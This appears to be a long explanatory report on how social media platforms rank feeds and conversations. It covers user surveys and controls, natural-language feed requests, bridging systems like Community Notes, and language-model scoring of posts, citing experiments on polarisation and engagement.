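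The 14-day test by Bakhshi and colleagues used the question about returning but also measured reactions the question doesn't mention. The prevalence of reported content fell by 1.36% and "not interested" feedback by 2.6%. Visits per user rose by 0.03%, with a margin of error of 0.026 percentage points. In 2024 Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence that item-level surveys helped retention, and this result provides only a little. Bakhshi and colleagues say it doesn't establish any longer-run value for users.

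### Problems with the answers

Small changes in the wording of a survey question can change the answers. Workshop participants said that asking users whether a post angers them often gets quite different answers from asking whether it would anger other people. People may admit to a reaction more easily when they can attribute it to others, but they may also misjudge how others would react.

Answers also cluster at the top of the scale. Participants said that it was hard to get anything but a 4 or a 5 out of 5, partly because "worth your time" is an easy standard to meet. A mildly amusing video and the best one of the year can both get a 5. YouTube responded with a scale that ran from "not good" through "good", "very good" and "extremely good" to "absolutely outstanding". This scale has only one negative option, but it separates the good from the excellent. Facebook's older method of making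 people choose between two stories avoids the clustering, but it can't show whether either story was worth seeing.

More seriously, a company can pick the question that gives the answer it wants. Cunningham and colleagues report that several platforms tried different wordings until they found questions whose answers correlated with their existing measures of quality. They note that a company can then use an innocuous question to justify a controversial intervention. Former employees have said that Facebook chose the "good for the world" question because the answers matched its other measures of misinformation.

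There is a reasonable case for this. If users dislike the same posts that professional raters mark down, the platform has better grounds than its own opinion for demoting those posts. But agreement means less if staff dropped every wording that produced disagreement. The platform could make its claim more credible by publishing all the questions it tried, or by choosing one before it saw the answers.

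Surveys about single items can also miss harm to individual participants when the item is a conversation. Suppose nine people in a thread enjoy making fun of the tenth. If the platform surveys one of them at random, there is a 90% chance that person will say the thread was fine. If it surveys all ten and averages their answers, the thread still scores 90%. The platform could rank threads by the least happy answer instead, but then anyone who lost an argument could lower the thread's rank. Neither rule would account for people outside the conversation who may be affected by it.

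### Surveys of overall experience

User-level surveys can reach the tenth person more easily. Meta ran one called TRIPS, which tracked the share of Facebook and Instagram users who said they had experienced bullying, misinformation and other problems in the previous seven days. Such a survey can also detect hostility that builds up over many mild replies. In a 2020 comparison with a holdout group, Instagram found that its recent changes hadn't reduced how many people reported bullying, but had made the bullying they reported less severe.

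Ranking changes have much less effect on answers to questions about satisfaction or well-being. Cunningham and colleagues report that even significant ranking changes have typically shifted broad measures by less than 0.05 standard deviations over six weeks. A feed is only one influence on how people feel about their lives, and most experiments change only part of the feed. The answers also vary widely for reasons unrelated to the platform.

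To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of d standard deviations, a platform needs roughly 16/d² survey answers in each group. An effect of 0.05 requires 6,400 answers per group, and an effect of 0.01 requires 160,000. If 2% of people respond, the platform must send 8 million invitations per group to detect the smaller effect.

A null result from a large survey, such as Facebook's on the 2018 change, shows that the average effect was small, but the effect on some users may still have been substantial. If one user in 20 became worse off by 0.4 standard deviations and nobody else changed, the average would fall by only 0.02 standard deviations. Some workshop participants often saw large differences between groups, while others found them rare. YouTube has tried to help a minority of users by reducing the "unhealthy" content shown to the 5% who saw the most of it.

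A small average effect can also matter in a large population. Suppose 10% of users fall below some threshold for poor well-being. If everyone's well-being rose by 0.02 standard deviations, the share would drop to about 9.65%, a difference of 3.5 million people on a platform with a billion users. A comparison between the two groups also misses effects that reach both, such as angrier posts from publishers. A null result is therefore compatible with hidden harm or benefit, though it isn't evidence of either.

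One platform advised that "a narrow scope works". When Instagram hid like counts, reports of unfavourable comparison with others fell by 2%, while general well-being didn't change. A team that wants to reduce unwanted messages from strangers to teenagers should therefore ask teenagers about those messages rather than about their happiness.

### Buttons and settings

Unlike surveys, controls are available whenever people want to use them. But most platforms at the workshop said that only a few percent of their users used any ranking controls other than following accounts. One platform increased participation up to tenfold with measures such as putting a control on every post.

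Defaults strongly affect how people use controls. According to an internal Meta document from 2021, quoted in a Massachusetts lawsuit against the company, 0.72% of people hid like counts when they had to turn the setting on, while 35% left them hidden when Meta hid them by default. If the two groups were similar, about a third of users would accept either setting, so the default determined whether they saw like counts. The other 65% turned the counts back on, so low use of a control doesn't always mean that people can't find it or can't be bothered to use it.

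Feeling in control is also different from having control. Stray and colleagues cite research in which controls that did nothing could increase satisfaction, and other research in which people didn't notice the large effects of controls that worked, so a platform can't judge a control only by asking whether people like having it.

Even rare clicks can be useful if a model learns from them. Meta found that some people like a post and then ask to see less of that kind, a preference that the like alone would hide. In 2022 Facebook used small acts of negative feedback, such as clicking the X in the corner of a post, to train a "dislike" model. Negative reactions were only about 0.5% as common as positive ones, but the model could estimate for any user and post how likely a dislike was. Compared with the ordinary feed, ranking with this model changed the following:

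| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Survey: worth your time | +3.3% |
| Survey: helps to understand political issues | +3.9% |
| Survey: leads to useful political discussions | +4.3% |
| Viral inflammatory content | −8% to −10% |

These results are more persuasive than the better ratings on Reels, because Facebook trained the model on clicks and tested it with survey questions. The gains are modest, and Cunningham and colleagues don't report what happened to time spent or visits.

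People can misuse controls to affect what others see, for example by reporting posts from the other side in an argument. A platform can limit the damage by capping each account's influence. If an account files 100 reports in a day, the platform can count each as a hundredth of a report, so that together they count as one. Some platforms have explored trust scores, which help them decide whether to demote a post immediately or send it to a person for review. These measures work better against one account that files many reports than against 100 people who agree to file one each.

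### Telling a feed what to show

Since late 2025, several platforms have let people describe what they want in ordinary words. Adam Mosseri, who runs Instagram, explains in a June 2026 essay reproduced in Civic Tech Field Guide's *Your Algorithm* that language models made this possible. Ranking systems store each post as a set of coordinates, with similar posts close together, but people can't tell what the coordinates mean. A language model can give a cluster of posts a readable name, such as "men's fashion", so users can ask for more or less of it.

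Instagram's version, also called "Your Algorithm", shows people a summary of the topics that influence their recommendations and lets them add or remove topics. The control began with short videos in the United States in December 2025 and covered the main feed by June 2026, according to Instagram's *Introducing a new way to see and control your algorithm* (2025, since updated).

Threads, Meta's text-based network, first let users adjust their feeds through public requests. Someone who posts "Dear Algo, show me more posts about podcasts" gets an adjusted feed for three days, and others can repost the request to apply it to their own feeds (The Indian Express, *No more menu diving*). In June 2026, Threads added private requests that last one, three or seven days (Syzov, 2026, *Наступний крок еволюції соціальних мереж*, "The next step in the evolution of social networks").

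Instagram's announcements include no figures on how many people use the feature or whether it makes them more satisfied. When Instagram extended it to English speakers worldwide, Social Media Today said it might give people "at least the illusion" of influence, a fair worry given the research on controls that do nothing. Meta also has a commercial reason for caution. Social Media Today argues that recommendations now drive the growth in engagement across its apps, so usage could fall if many people changed their recommendations.

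Mosseri has nevertheless shown prototypes that would make the controls easier to reach, including one that opens them when the user pulls down on the feed. The Next Web's *Instagram wants to make algorithm customisation a core part of the app* (2026) notes that in the most popular comments on his post, users asked instead for a feed of the people they follow.

Research prototypes provide some evidence that how a platform collects requests matters. Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Social Media Feed Elicitation* that people often fail to foresee gaps in their own descriptions. Someone who asks for "no politics" may still want to hear about a strike at her workplace. The researchers built an interactive interview that helps people find such cases, and used the answers to create feeds on the social network Bluesky. Participants significantly preferred these feeds to the ones they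 had described without help. The interview therefore improved the requests, but this result doesn't show that many people would complete one.

*PILOT* (2025) describes another prototype, in which a language model turns a request into rules that take effect only when the user accepts them. The user can later edit a rule or return to an earlier version, so a misunderstanding is easier to find and undo. But the researchers found that literal rules couldn't always express what people meant.

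Participants in the 2024 workshop had doubted that people who rarely press a button would write whole sentences. Topics are also a poor way to ask for better conversations, because a request for more posts about parking charges could bring a helpful explanation or an exchange of insults. Mosseri says Instagram is working on requests for moods and "vibes", which might help if the system can recognise them.

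Instagram will soon offer US teenagers the simpler option that many commenters wanted. From December, they can choose a chronological feed with posts only from accounts they follow, as part of Meta's settlement with state attorneys general (Hutchinson, 2026, *Instagram implements algorithm opt-out for US teens*). Parents who supervise an account can make this feed the default. If teenagers treat the feed as people treated hidden like counts, the parents' setting will affect far more supervised teenagers than an option they have to find themselves.

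## Ranking by approval across divided groups

Platforms use surveys and controls to learn what individual users want. Bridging ranks an item higher when groups that usually disagree both approve of it. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025), about a project with Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders, calls the most common version "diverse approval". A designer can name the groups in advance, such as supporters of two parties, or let software find them from how people vote on items.

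Suppose two groups of equal size see two posts:

| | Group A approves | Group B approves | Average | Product | Lower figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post P | 90% | 10% | 50% | 0.09 | 10% |
| Post Q | 60% | 50% | 55% | 0.30 | 50% |

The averages are close, but Q's product is more than three times P's. The product is the chance that a random member of group A and a random member of group B both approve. Some systems instead rank each item by its approval in the group that likes it least. This can change the ranking. A post with 95% approval in one group and 35% in the other would rank above Q by the product (0.33) but below it by the lower approval rate.

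Unlike popularity, bridging doesn't depend on group size. If group A made up four-fifths of users, P would have 74% approval overall and Q only 58%, but their products would stay the same.

Approval across groups also differs from neutrality. A notice that the council meets on Tuesday takes no side, but if only 15% of each group cares enough to approve, the product of the two approval rates is about 0.02. Most people in both groups could approve of a post demanding the closure of a dangerous junction, even though it takes a firm side.

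Bridging is also different from showing people opposing views. A platform could show group B more posts like P, but nine in ten of its members wouldn't approve of them. A bridging system would rank P low for both groups. In *Birdwatch*, Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022) cite research in which breaking up echo chambers increased polarisation.

### How Community Notes finds agreement

The best-known bridging system is Community Notes, which Twitter launched as a pilot called Birdwatch in January 2021. Contributors write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other contributors rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). Ordinary users see a note only if the algorithm finds agreement among raters who usually disagree.

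Wojcik and colleagues, who worked at Twitter, model each rating like this:

predicted rating = constant + rater term + note term + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The constant reflects how favourable ratings are in general, and the rater term reflects how generous this rater is. Each viewpoint is a positive or negative number that the algorithm learns from past ratings, so nobody has to declare a party. The product of the rater's and the note's viewpoints raises the predicted rating if they have the same sign and lowers it if their signs differ. The note term is the approval that the other terms don't account for.

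The algorithm chooses the numbers that bring its predictions closest to the real ratings, with a penalty for large numbers. The penalty is five times as heavy on the note term as on the viewpoints, so the algorithm attributes approval to shared viewpoints where it can. A note appears if its term is at least 0.40 and is labeled "not helpful" if its term is −0.08 or lower. Notes in between are labeled "needs more ratings". *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes the same core formula and 0.40 threshold, which X now combines with protections against abuse.

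Suppose 90 raters from camp A (viewpoint +1) and 10 from camp B (viewpoint −1) rate two notes on a politician's post. Both notes correct a wrong figure, but one also takes a swipe at the politician. The constant is 0.3 and every rater term is zero. Without the penalties, the best fit is:

| | Note with a swipe | Plain note |
|---|---|---|
| Camp A finds it helpful | 95% | 80% |
| Camp B finds it helpful | 10% | 80% |
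| All 100 raters find it helpful | 86.5% | 80% |
| Note's viewpoint | 0.425 | 0 |
| **Note term** | **0.225** | **0.5** |

For the note with the swipe, the formula gives 0.3 + 0.225 + 0.425 = 0.95 in camp A and 0.3 + 0.225 − 0.425 = 0.10 in camp B. The new algorithm hides this note and shows the plain one. Twitter's earlier rule would have done the reverse, because it accepted any note that 84% of raters found helpful.

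The published penalties make the system more cautious. If the constant and the raters' viewpoints stay fixed, the penalties reduce the plain note's term to about 0.36, and the note stays hidden because ten raters from camp B are too few to rule out that it mainly appeals to camp A. With 50 raters from each camp, the term would be about 0.43 and the note would appear.

Without penalties, the note term in this example is the average of the two camps' approval rates, minus the constant. Posts P and Q would get 0.20 and 0.25, which are much closer together than their products. The need for approval from both camps therefore comes mostly from the high threshold. A note needs an average of at least 70% across the two camps, and since neither camp can exceed 100%, at least 40% of the less enthusiastic camp must approve.

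In a Twitter survey in December 2021, people who saw notes chosen by the algorithm were 41% less likely to agree with a misleading tweet than people who saw no note, compared with 22% for notes chosen by the 84% rule. Twitter used the same survey to pick the algorithm from several candidates, which tends to overstate the chosen algorithm's effect. In a new survey in April 2022, the effect was 26%, though some of the notes in it had scored too low to appear on Twitter. In live tests, people who saw notes were 25% to 34% less likely to like or retweet the post.

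### Speed and coverage in 2026

Agreement across divided groups takes time. Arora, Aouidef and Goel (2026), in *Community Notes Across Platforms*, cite a median delay of 18.1 hours between when a post is published and when its note is displayed. Posts have an average repost half-life of only 6.25 hours. If half of the remaining reposts happened in each 6.25-hour period, about 87% of them would come before the note.

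*Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media* (2024) estimates that a note reduces the spread of a post by 62% once the note appears. If so, a note that appeared after 18.1 hours would prevent only about 8% of all reposts. The study estimates that notes displayed after two hours would have prevented 53%.

X is trying to get corrections to people who have already spread a post. Musk announced in July that X would send users a direct message if a note corrected something they had interacted with, according to Engadget's *Elon Musk says X will DM you about posts* (2026).

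Much of the delay comes before anyone writes a note. In *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025), posts waited a median of 15.3 hours for their first helpful note, but notes took a median of 6.2 hours after submission to earn a "helpful" rating. Since September 2025, X has let outside developers' AI systems write notes, although people still rate them. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* that notes shown per day had risen by 86% a year later. The researchers run the system for X, and their own AI writer produced 41% of proposed notes and 52% of displayed ones in June 2026.

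That AI writer uses a model to predict which posts will receive a note that raters find helpful. This saves raters' time, but it may also steer the writer towards claims that people already agree on. The number of notes shown could then grow without much improvement on contested claims.

Most notes never appear. Of the 1.85 million that contributors had written by January 2025, Selvam and colleagues count 7.9% as helpful, 4.0% as not helpful and 88.1% as undecided. Miller and colleagues found that 54% of undecided notes had fewer than the ten ratings a note needs in practice to be displayed. The others had enough ratings but not enough agreement. The share of notes rated helpful also varies by language. *Community Notes* (2025) found an average of 10.9% in languages with more than 1,000 notes, but only 5.83% in Polish.

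Coverage of election claims looks worse. On 19 October 2026 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reviewed 189 X posts that repeated false claims about the US midterm elections. By the next day only 13 had a note, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's X 'Failed' to Flag 93% of False US Midterm Claims* (2026). NewsGuard looked only for claims in its own database, and its count can't show whether the other posts had no note because nobody wrote one, too few people rated it, or the raters didn't agree.

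Meta is nevertheless extending the model. The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* reports that in September Meta began testing its own version in 16 Spanish-speaking countries, as a step towards replacing professional fact-checking. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews its moderation decisions, has said such notes are not an adequate replacement.

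Reusing notes could save time when a claim recurs. Arora and colleagues took 340 claims that had received helpful notes on X and found 140 of them on Bluesky. For 48% of the matching Bluesky posts, the note already existed when the post appeared. But when the researchers automated the matching, only 73% of the selected notes fitted the post.

### Bridging in comments and feeds

A note makes a factual claim about a public post, and bystanders are well placed to judge whether it helps. It is less certain whether bridging also identifies good conversation.

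In an internal study of comments in 2020, Facebook found that content with a politically diverse audience of engaged users tended to be of much higher quality than content with a uniform one. Cunningham and colleagues report that the signs of quality included less engagement with bullying comments and more "affiliative, helpful, and respectful language." They don't give the size of the difference. The topic might also explain the result, since a thread about recipes could attract supporters of every party and stay polite.

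A bridging system has to count actions that express approval, because rewarding comments from opposing sides would promote quarrels like the one under BuzzFeed's 2018 post about white people.

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, tested bridging with a browser extension that altered people's Facebook, Reddit and X feeds. In a six-month experiment during and after the 2024 US election campaign, they randomly assigned 9,386 people to an unchanged feed or one of five alternatives. One alternative, Diverse Approval, replaced political and social posts with others that a language model predicted both average Republicans and average Democrats would find "valuable, interesting, and engaging".

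Taken together, the five alternatives reduced hostility between supporters of the two parties by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's feelings about their own party and the other one narrowed by 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. The effect of Diverse Approval alone went in the same direction but wasn't statistically significant. Two other alternatives had significant effects. One added news from credible and politically varied sources, and the other used text classifiers to promote constructive posts and demote toxic ones.

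The experiment was too small to settle whether Diverse Approval works. By the rule of 16/d², detecting an effect of 0.03 standard deviations takes roughly 18,000 answers per group, and this group had 1,433 people. Comparing people's answers with their own earlier ones lowers the requirement, but probably not by enough. The experiment also used a language model to predict what Republicans and Democrats would think, so it did not test ranking by their actual approval.

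Diverse Approval reduced the time people spent on X, while the other four alternatives appeared to increase it. It made no significant difference to time spent on Facebook or Reddit. X, at least, would therefore have some commercial reason to prefer the other alternatives.

### Choosing the division

An item can bridge one division but not another. Suppose 60% of left-wing users and 60% of right-wing users approve of a comment about rent controls. Every tenant might approve of the same comment, but only 20% of landlords. A system that groups users by party would classify the comment as common ground, while one that groups them into tenants and landlords would classify it as one side's demand.

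Community Notes learns the division between raters from their ratings, so nobody at X has to choose it. But *Two Fault Lines* (2026) explains that the algorithm places every rater on a single line with two camps. Twitter's researchers tried adding a second dimension in 2022, and the error in predicting ratings fell only from 0.076 to 0.073. One division was enough for most ratings at the time, although a second might have mattered for a few notes, such as ones about a dispute between landlords and tenants. A more cautious system could require agreement across several divisions, but fewer items would pass.

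Critics also worry that only vague or bland items can please both sides. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) tested part of this claim with four sets of votes from Pol.is, a website where people agree or disagree with each other's statements. The study measured bridging as a statement's approval in the less favourable of two opinion groups, and found no significant link between bridging and ambiguity in any set. Vague statements didn't win over opponents, and there were signs that they dampened supporters' enthusiasm. But a clear statement can still be bland ("children should be safe on their way to school"), and the study doesn't rule out that bridging favours such statements.

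### Complaints that one side rejects

Requiring both sides to approve gives each side a veto. After the Los Angeles mayoral primary on 2 June 2026, posts on X claimed that one update of 24,000 votes included none for Spencer Pratt, a conservative candidate. Agents of Influence's *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election* (2026) explains that an automated feed had published the other candidates' votes a minute before his. Across the two updates, he received 21,870 votes, more than either of his main rivals.

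By 10 June, contributors had written 60 notes on 29 of these posts, which together had about 25 million views. Fifty-one of the notes correctly said that the claim was false, but none of them appeared. Most had plenty of ratings, but the raters did not agree, even though the county's figures were public and a federal prosecutor appointed by the Trump administration had called the claim false.

The veto also blocked the eight of the 60 notes that defended the false claim. Bridging is a cautious way to decide what to display under a platform's name. But hiding a correction does more harm when the false claim is urgent and easy to check, so a platform could send such claims to election officials or professional fact-checkers instead of waiting for agreement.

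Complaints from a minority spread across both camps can also fail, because most people in each camp don't share the problem. Suppose wheelchair users complain about a broken station lift, and 20% of each camp approves of the complaint. The camps agree exactly, but the product of their approval rates is only 0.04, well below Q's 0.30.

*Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere* (2025) tests a remedy on comments about American campus protests. It selects comments by diverse approval, with and without a condition called justified representation. If a platform picks ten comments for 1,000 people, the condition requires that in any group of at least 100 who all approve of the same comment, at least one person approves of something on the final list. The 200 people who support the complaint about the lift would qualify as such a group, but the condition doesn't guarantee that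 the complaint is selected. If 101 of them approved of other comments on the list, the remaining 99 would be too few for the condition to apply.

### Coordinated raters

Bridging is harder to manipulate than a simple vote, because a thousand fake accounts with the same viewpoint add little to a note's score. But coordinated accounts can pretend to hold different viewpoints. Using past data from X, Selvam and colleagues estimate that fewer than ten coordinated ratings could have pushed up to 10.7% of notes with below-median scores over the threshold. They tested only the core formula, without X's other defences, such as detecting accounts that rate together. Several of the researchers work for X, which has since added protections against this manipulation.

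Blocking a good note may be easier than promoting a bad one, since raters only have to prevent agreement. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) ran the algorithm on more than 15,000 simulated datasets. In some of them, coordinated raters completely suppressed the helpful notes they targeted and left other notes largely unaffected. Simulations can't show how often this happens on X. In a case like the Los Angeles election, a coordinated campaign could look just like sincere disagreement.

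### Observers and participants

Approval from observers doesn't mean an exchange was good for the people in it. Suppose a teenager posts a video of himself singing badly, and 70% of left-wing users and 70% of right-wing users like the comments mocking him. The thread has a product of 0.49, far higher than Q's, because the two sides agree that he is ridiculous. Helen's thread about the new family could score as high if her neighbours vote for different parties but share the same prejudice.

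Bridging also has little useful data in private conversations. Ruth's relatives may all vote the same way, and strangers' opinions of their condolences shouldn't affect whether her friends see the news. A platform could limit bridging to public threads on disputed subjects, where approval from both sides provides information that a count of likes doesn't. It could also ask participants whether they were glad to have taken part, and stop promoting a thread if someone in it reports abuse, which would give the teenager a way to object to the comments about him.

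## Using language models to score posts and conversations

Likes, survey answers and votes are responses to a conversation, but a platform can also use a model to score the conversation itself. Toxicity classifiers already do this, but each one is trained on many human-rated comments to apply a single definition. A large language model can apply a new definition written in ordinary sentences, so a platform that wants to measure curiosity or good reasoning needs rated examples only to check the model.

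Jia, Lam and colleagues (2023), in *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions*, set out the method in four steps:

1. Choose a concept that social scientists have already defined and measured.
2. Turn the definition into a rubric, which lists what to look for and how many points it earns, and have people rate a sample of posts with it.
3. Give the rubric to a language model and compare its scores with the people's scores on posts that played no part in writing the instructions.
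4. Rerank a feed by the model's scores and test the effect on users.

The last step is necessary because a model can agree perfectly with its raters about something that makes no difference to readers.

### A rubric for two quarrels

One of the usual criteria for good deliberation is reflexivity, which means taking in other people's arguments and being ready to reconsider one's own. In the three-point format that Jia and colleagues use, a rubric for it might read:

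- Factor A: the comment responds to a reason or objection that the other person has given.
- Factor B: the comment gives a reason for the writer's view, or revises that view.
- Score 3 for both factors, 2 for one and 1 for neither. Ignore swearing and insults.

The table shows it applied to invented comments from thread B, where strangers insult each other over parking charges, and thread C, where Omar and a stranger argue about banning cars.

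| Thread | Comment | Factor A | Factor B | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | "Only a clown would defend these charges." | no | no | 1 |
| B | "The high street's dead because of them, you muppet." | no | yes | 2 |
| C | "'Everyone can walk'? My mum's in a wheelchair, you smug idiot." | yes | yes | 3 |
| C | "Stop shouting at me." | no | no | 1 |
| C | "I hadn't thought about disabled residents. I've changed my mind." | yes | yes | 3 |

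If the ten-comment chain in thread B has nine 1s and one 2, it averages 1.1. If the chain in thread C has five 1s, two 2s and three 3s, it averages 1.8. The rubric gives the threads different scores even though both are full of insults.

The platform still has to decide how to combine the scores. If it scores each thread by its worst comment, every thread gets a 1. Timing matters too, because Omar changes his mind only at the end. If two of the three 3s come in the last two comments, the first eight average 1.5, and the feed has to rank the thread on that weaker evidence until the last two arrive.

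The rubric, like any measure of deliberation, would give the condolences for Ruth's father a low score, so a model would first have to check whether a thread is a dispute. The platform could write a different rubric for Helen's gossip about the new family, with which a model would check whether a comment belittles people for who they are, including people who aren't present. The model might still miss the neighbours' hints.

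### Scoring posts for anti-democratic attitudes

Jia and colleagues applied their method to a concept with eight parts, including dislike of the other party's supporters, support for partisan violence and distrust of facts that favour the other side. They adapted a survey scale developed by political scientists to rate how much a post would encourage each attitude in a reader, from 1 to 3, so a post's total runs from 8 to 24. Two of the researchers rated 405 political Facebook posts and agreed closely (0.895, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance).

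On 200 posts held out for testing, GPT-4's total scores had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the human totals. Its agreement on the separate parts was uneven. For "support for undemocratic practices", the human raters gave 99% of the posts the lowest rating, so a model that always answered 1 would have matched them 99% of the time. GPT-4 matched them only 72.5% of the time. The rubric's wording may partly explain this. It gives a 2 on that part to any post with partisan name-calling, emotion or exaggeration, even if the post supports nothing undemocratic, and GPT-4 may have followed this rule more literally than the human raters did.

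The researchers first tested the human scores. In March 2023 they assigned 1,380 American partisans to one of six versions of a mock feed, each with 60 political posts, or to no feed. Participants then rated their feelings towards the other party's supporters from 0 to 100. The table compares their hostility with that of participants whose feed ranked posts by engagement.

| Feed | Difference in hostility (points) |
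|---|---|
| Anti-democratic posts moved to the bottom | −5.0 |
| Anti-democratic posts replaced with others | −4.5 |
| Anti-democratic posts blurred behind a warning | −3.2 (not significant) |
| Newest posts first | −4.8 |
| Balanced between left and right | −1.0 (not significant) |
| No feed | −8.1 |

Showing the newest posts first worked about as well as scoring them. People who read nothing were the least hostile, though not significantly less hostile than those with the downranked feed. The experiment is therefore better evidence against ranking political posts by engagement than for scoring them.

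A second experiment, with 558 people, tested GPT-4's scores. People were 5.5 points less hostile with a feed that moved down posts GPT-4 rated as anti-democratic than with the engagement feed, an effect of 0.25 standard deviations. The human scores produced almost the same result.

Neither experiment found a significant difference in time spent on the feed. In the second, people spent 326 seconds on the feed ranked by GPT-4 and 318 on the engagement feed. But the researchers had asked everyone to read 60 posts, so these times are weak evidence of whether people would stay on a real platform. The mock feed was also entirely political. Jia and colleagues cite estimates that politics makes up only about 6% of the posts people see on Twitter and 2% on Facebook.

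### Reranking live feeds on X

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) applied the same eight-part scale to people's own feeds. *Science* published a later version in 2025; the figures here come from the 2024 preprint.

In the summer of 2024, 1,256 American partisans completed a ten-day study. A browser extension sent each person's For You feed to the researchers' server, where a language model marked a political post as hostile if it expressed at least four of the eight attitudes. About one post in ten met this standard. After three days with no changes, the extension moved hostile posts far down some participants' feeds. In a parallel experiment, it added hostile posts that matched the participant's politics. Each experiment had its own control group.

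| Difference from the control group | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure to hostile posts | −91% | +23% |
| Warmth towards the other party after the study (0–100) | +2.1 | −2.5 |
| Anger while using the feed (0–100) | −5.1 | +5.1 |
| Sadness while using the feed (0–100) | −3.7 | +4.4 |

The changes in warmth are small, and each is only just statistically significant. Plausible values for the first change run from 0.15 to 4.06 points. But the two experiments produced opposite effects of similar size, which makes chance a less likely explanation. The effects on anger and sadness had disappeared by the final survey.

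Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in visits, time spent, likes or reshares, and expect that any real effect would be small. But their estimates are also consistent with a drop in engagement. People shown fewer hostile posts liked 4.15% of posts, compared with 4.96% in the control group (a relative fall of 16%), and reshared 0.46%, compared with 0.74% (a relative fall of 38%). People shown more hostile posts liked and reshared at higher rates than the control group. A platform would want a larger test before concluding that it could demote hostile posts without losing engagement.

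### Jigsaw's classifiers and the Prosocial Ranking Challenge

A feed can also promote posts for their good qualities. In April 2024 Jigsaw added "experimental bridging attributes" to Perspective API, its service for scoring comments. The attributes include nuance, curiosity, reasoning and personal stories, according to Hi-Network's *Google's Jigsaw subsidiary adds AI tools to build a nicer internet* (2024). A platform can use Perspective's score for each attribute without writing its own rubric, but it has to accept Jigsaw's definitions.

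Two of the five alternative feeds in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, the six-month experiment on Facebook, Reddit and X, relied on these classifiers. Stray and colleagues ranked posts and comments in the first by their average score on attributes such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning. In the second, they subtracted the average score on negative attributes such as insults, moral outrage and attacks on someone's identity. With three attributes of each kind and invented scores, the two formulas work like this:

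| Comment | Compassion, curiosity, reasoning | Average | Insult, outrage, identity attack | Average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The stranger's point about the wheelchair | 0.4, 0.1, 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.8, 0.6, 0.1 | 0.5 | −0.1 |
| A cousin's condolences | 0.9, 0, 0 | 0.3 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | +0.3 |
| A plain insult | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

The first formula ranks the rude but useful point above the condolences, and the second reverses that order. Averaging also lowers the scores of comments that are good in only one way. The condolences get 0.9 for compassion but only 0.3 overall, because grieving relatives have no reason to show curiosity or make an argument.

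The second formula reduced hostility between the parties' supporters by 0.042 standard deviations, enough to move someone at the midpoint of the distribution past fewer than 2% of other people. The first formula had no significant effect, but the difference between the two feeds was not significant either, so the experiment doesn't show whether demoting bad posts matters more than promoting good ones. Jigsaw helped fund both feeds.

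A third feed inserted posts from credible news organisations, chosen to match the user's interests, and reduced hostility by 0.044 standard deviations. The fourth used GPT-4o to find posts that challenge political stereotypes, such as a liberal group taking a conservative position. Neither the fourth feed nor the fifth, Diverse Approval, had a significant effect on hostility.

Averaged over all five alternatives, people's active time changed by only seconds a day:

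| Platform | Change in active time per day |
|---|---|
| Facebook | −22 seconds |
| Reddit | −12 seconds |
| X | +19 seconds |

The rise in time spent on X suggests that the platform had not already maximised it, since any change to the ranking should then have reduced it. Stray and colleagues conclude that some platforms can still do more good without losing business.

The changes lowered an index of users' experiences on the platforms by 0.038 standard deviations overall. Most of the decline came from the feed that added news (−0.068) and the one that challenged stereotypes (−0.064). The researchers don't know why, but suggest that negative news and contradicted beliefs can be unpleasant, and that the new posts may have displaced ones people valued. The second Jigsaw formula produced no significant decline and increased people's general trust in others. Across the five feeds, the experiment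 found no effect on well-being or empathy for the other side.

That makes the second Jigsaw formula the most promising of the five for conversation. Using it will require rebuilding the classifiers, because Perspective closes at the end of 2026. Retesting would be expensive too. When Stray and colleagues launched the challenge in January 2024, they estimated that recruiting and paying enough participants to test one ranking algorithm would cost about $50,000.

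### Ranking by values that users choose

In these experiments, researchers decided what the feed should encourage. Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, let users decide. They took 19 basic values from a theory by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, including caring, tradition, achievement and pleasure. GPT-4o scores how strongly a post supports each value, from 0 to 6, and the user gives each value a weight between −1 and 1:

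score = w(caring) × caring + w(achievement) × achievement + …

If a user weights caring at 1 and achievement at −0.5, a post with 4 for caring and 2 for achievement scores 3. A boast with 0 for caring and 6 for achievement scores −3. The formula has the same structure as X's weighted score, but its terms describe what a post expresses rather than what the viewer will probably do.

The researchers checked GPT-4o's scores against 4,562 posts that at least four people had labelled. The model's scores were 0.95 points from the average human score, while a typical rater's were 1.07 points from the average of the other raters. Individual raters did better than the model on the values of achievement, pleasure and novelty. Pleasure and novelty were also the values that appeared most strongly in the feeds X gave participants.

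The main experiments tested whether people could recognise the result. In the first, 141 X users saw two unlabelled versions of their own feed and picked the one they thought contained more of a value they held strongly. They were right 76.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In the second, 250 people adjusted the weights with sliders and then tried to identify their feed. They succeeded 72.6% of the time when they had changed one slider and 61.5% when they had changed several. Assuming that people who didn't recognise their feed guessed, about 45% recognised it after changing one slider and 23% after changing several. Sliders let people adjust a feed without describing it in words, but the effect of several settings at once is hard to see.

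People may also recognise a feed without wanting to use it. Each participant used the system in a single session, and the experiments did not measure whether people would engage with the new feed or come back to it. Participants' settings produced an order almost unrelated to X's (a rank correlation of 0.06), so in real use the new feed could raise or lower engagement a great deal.

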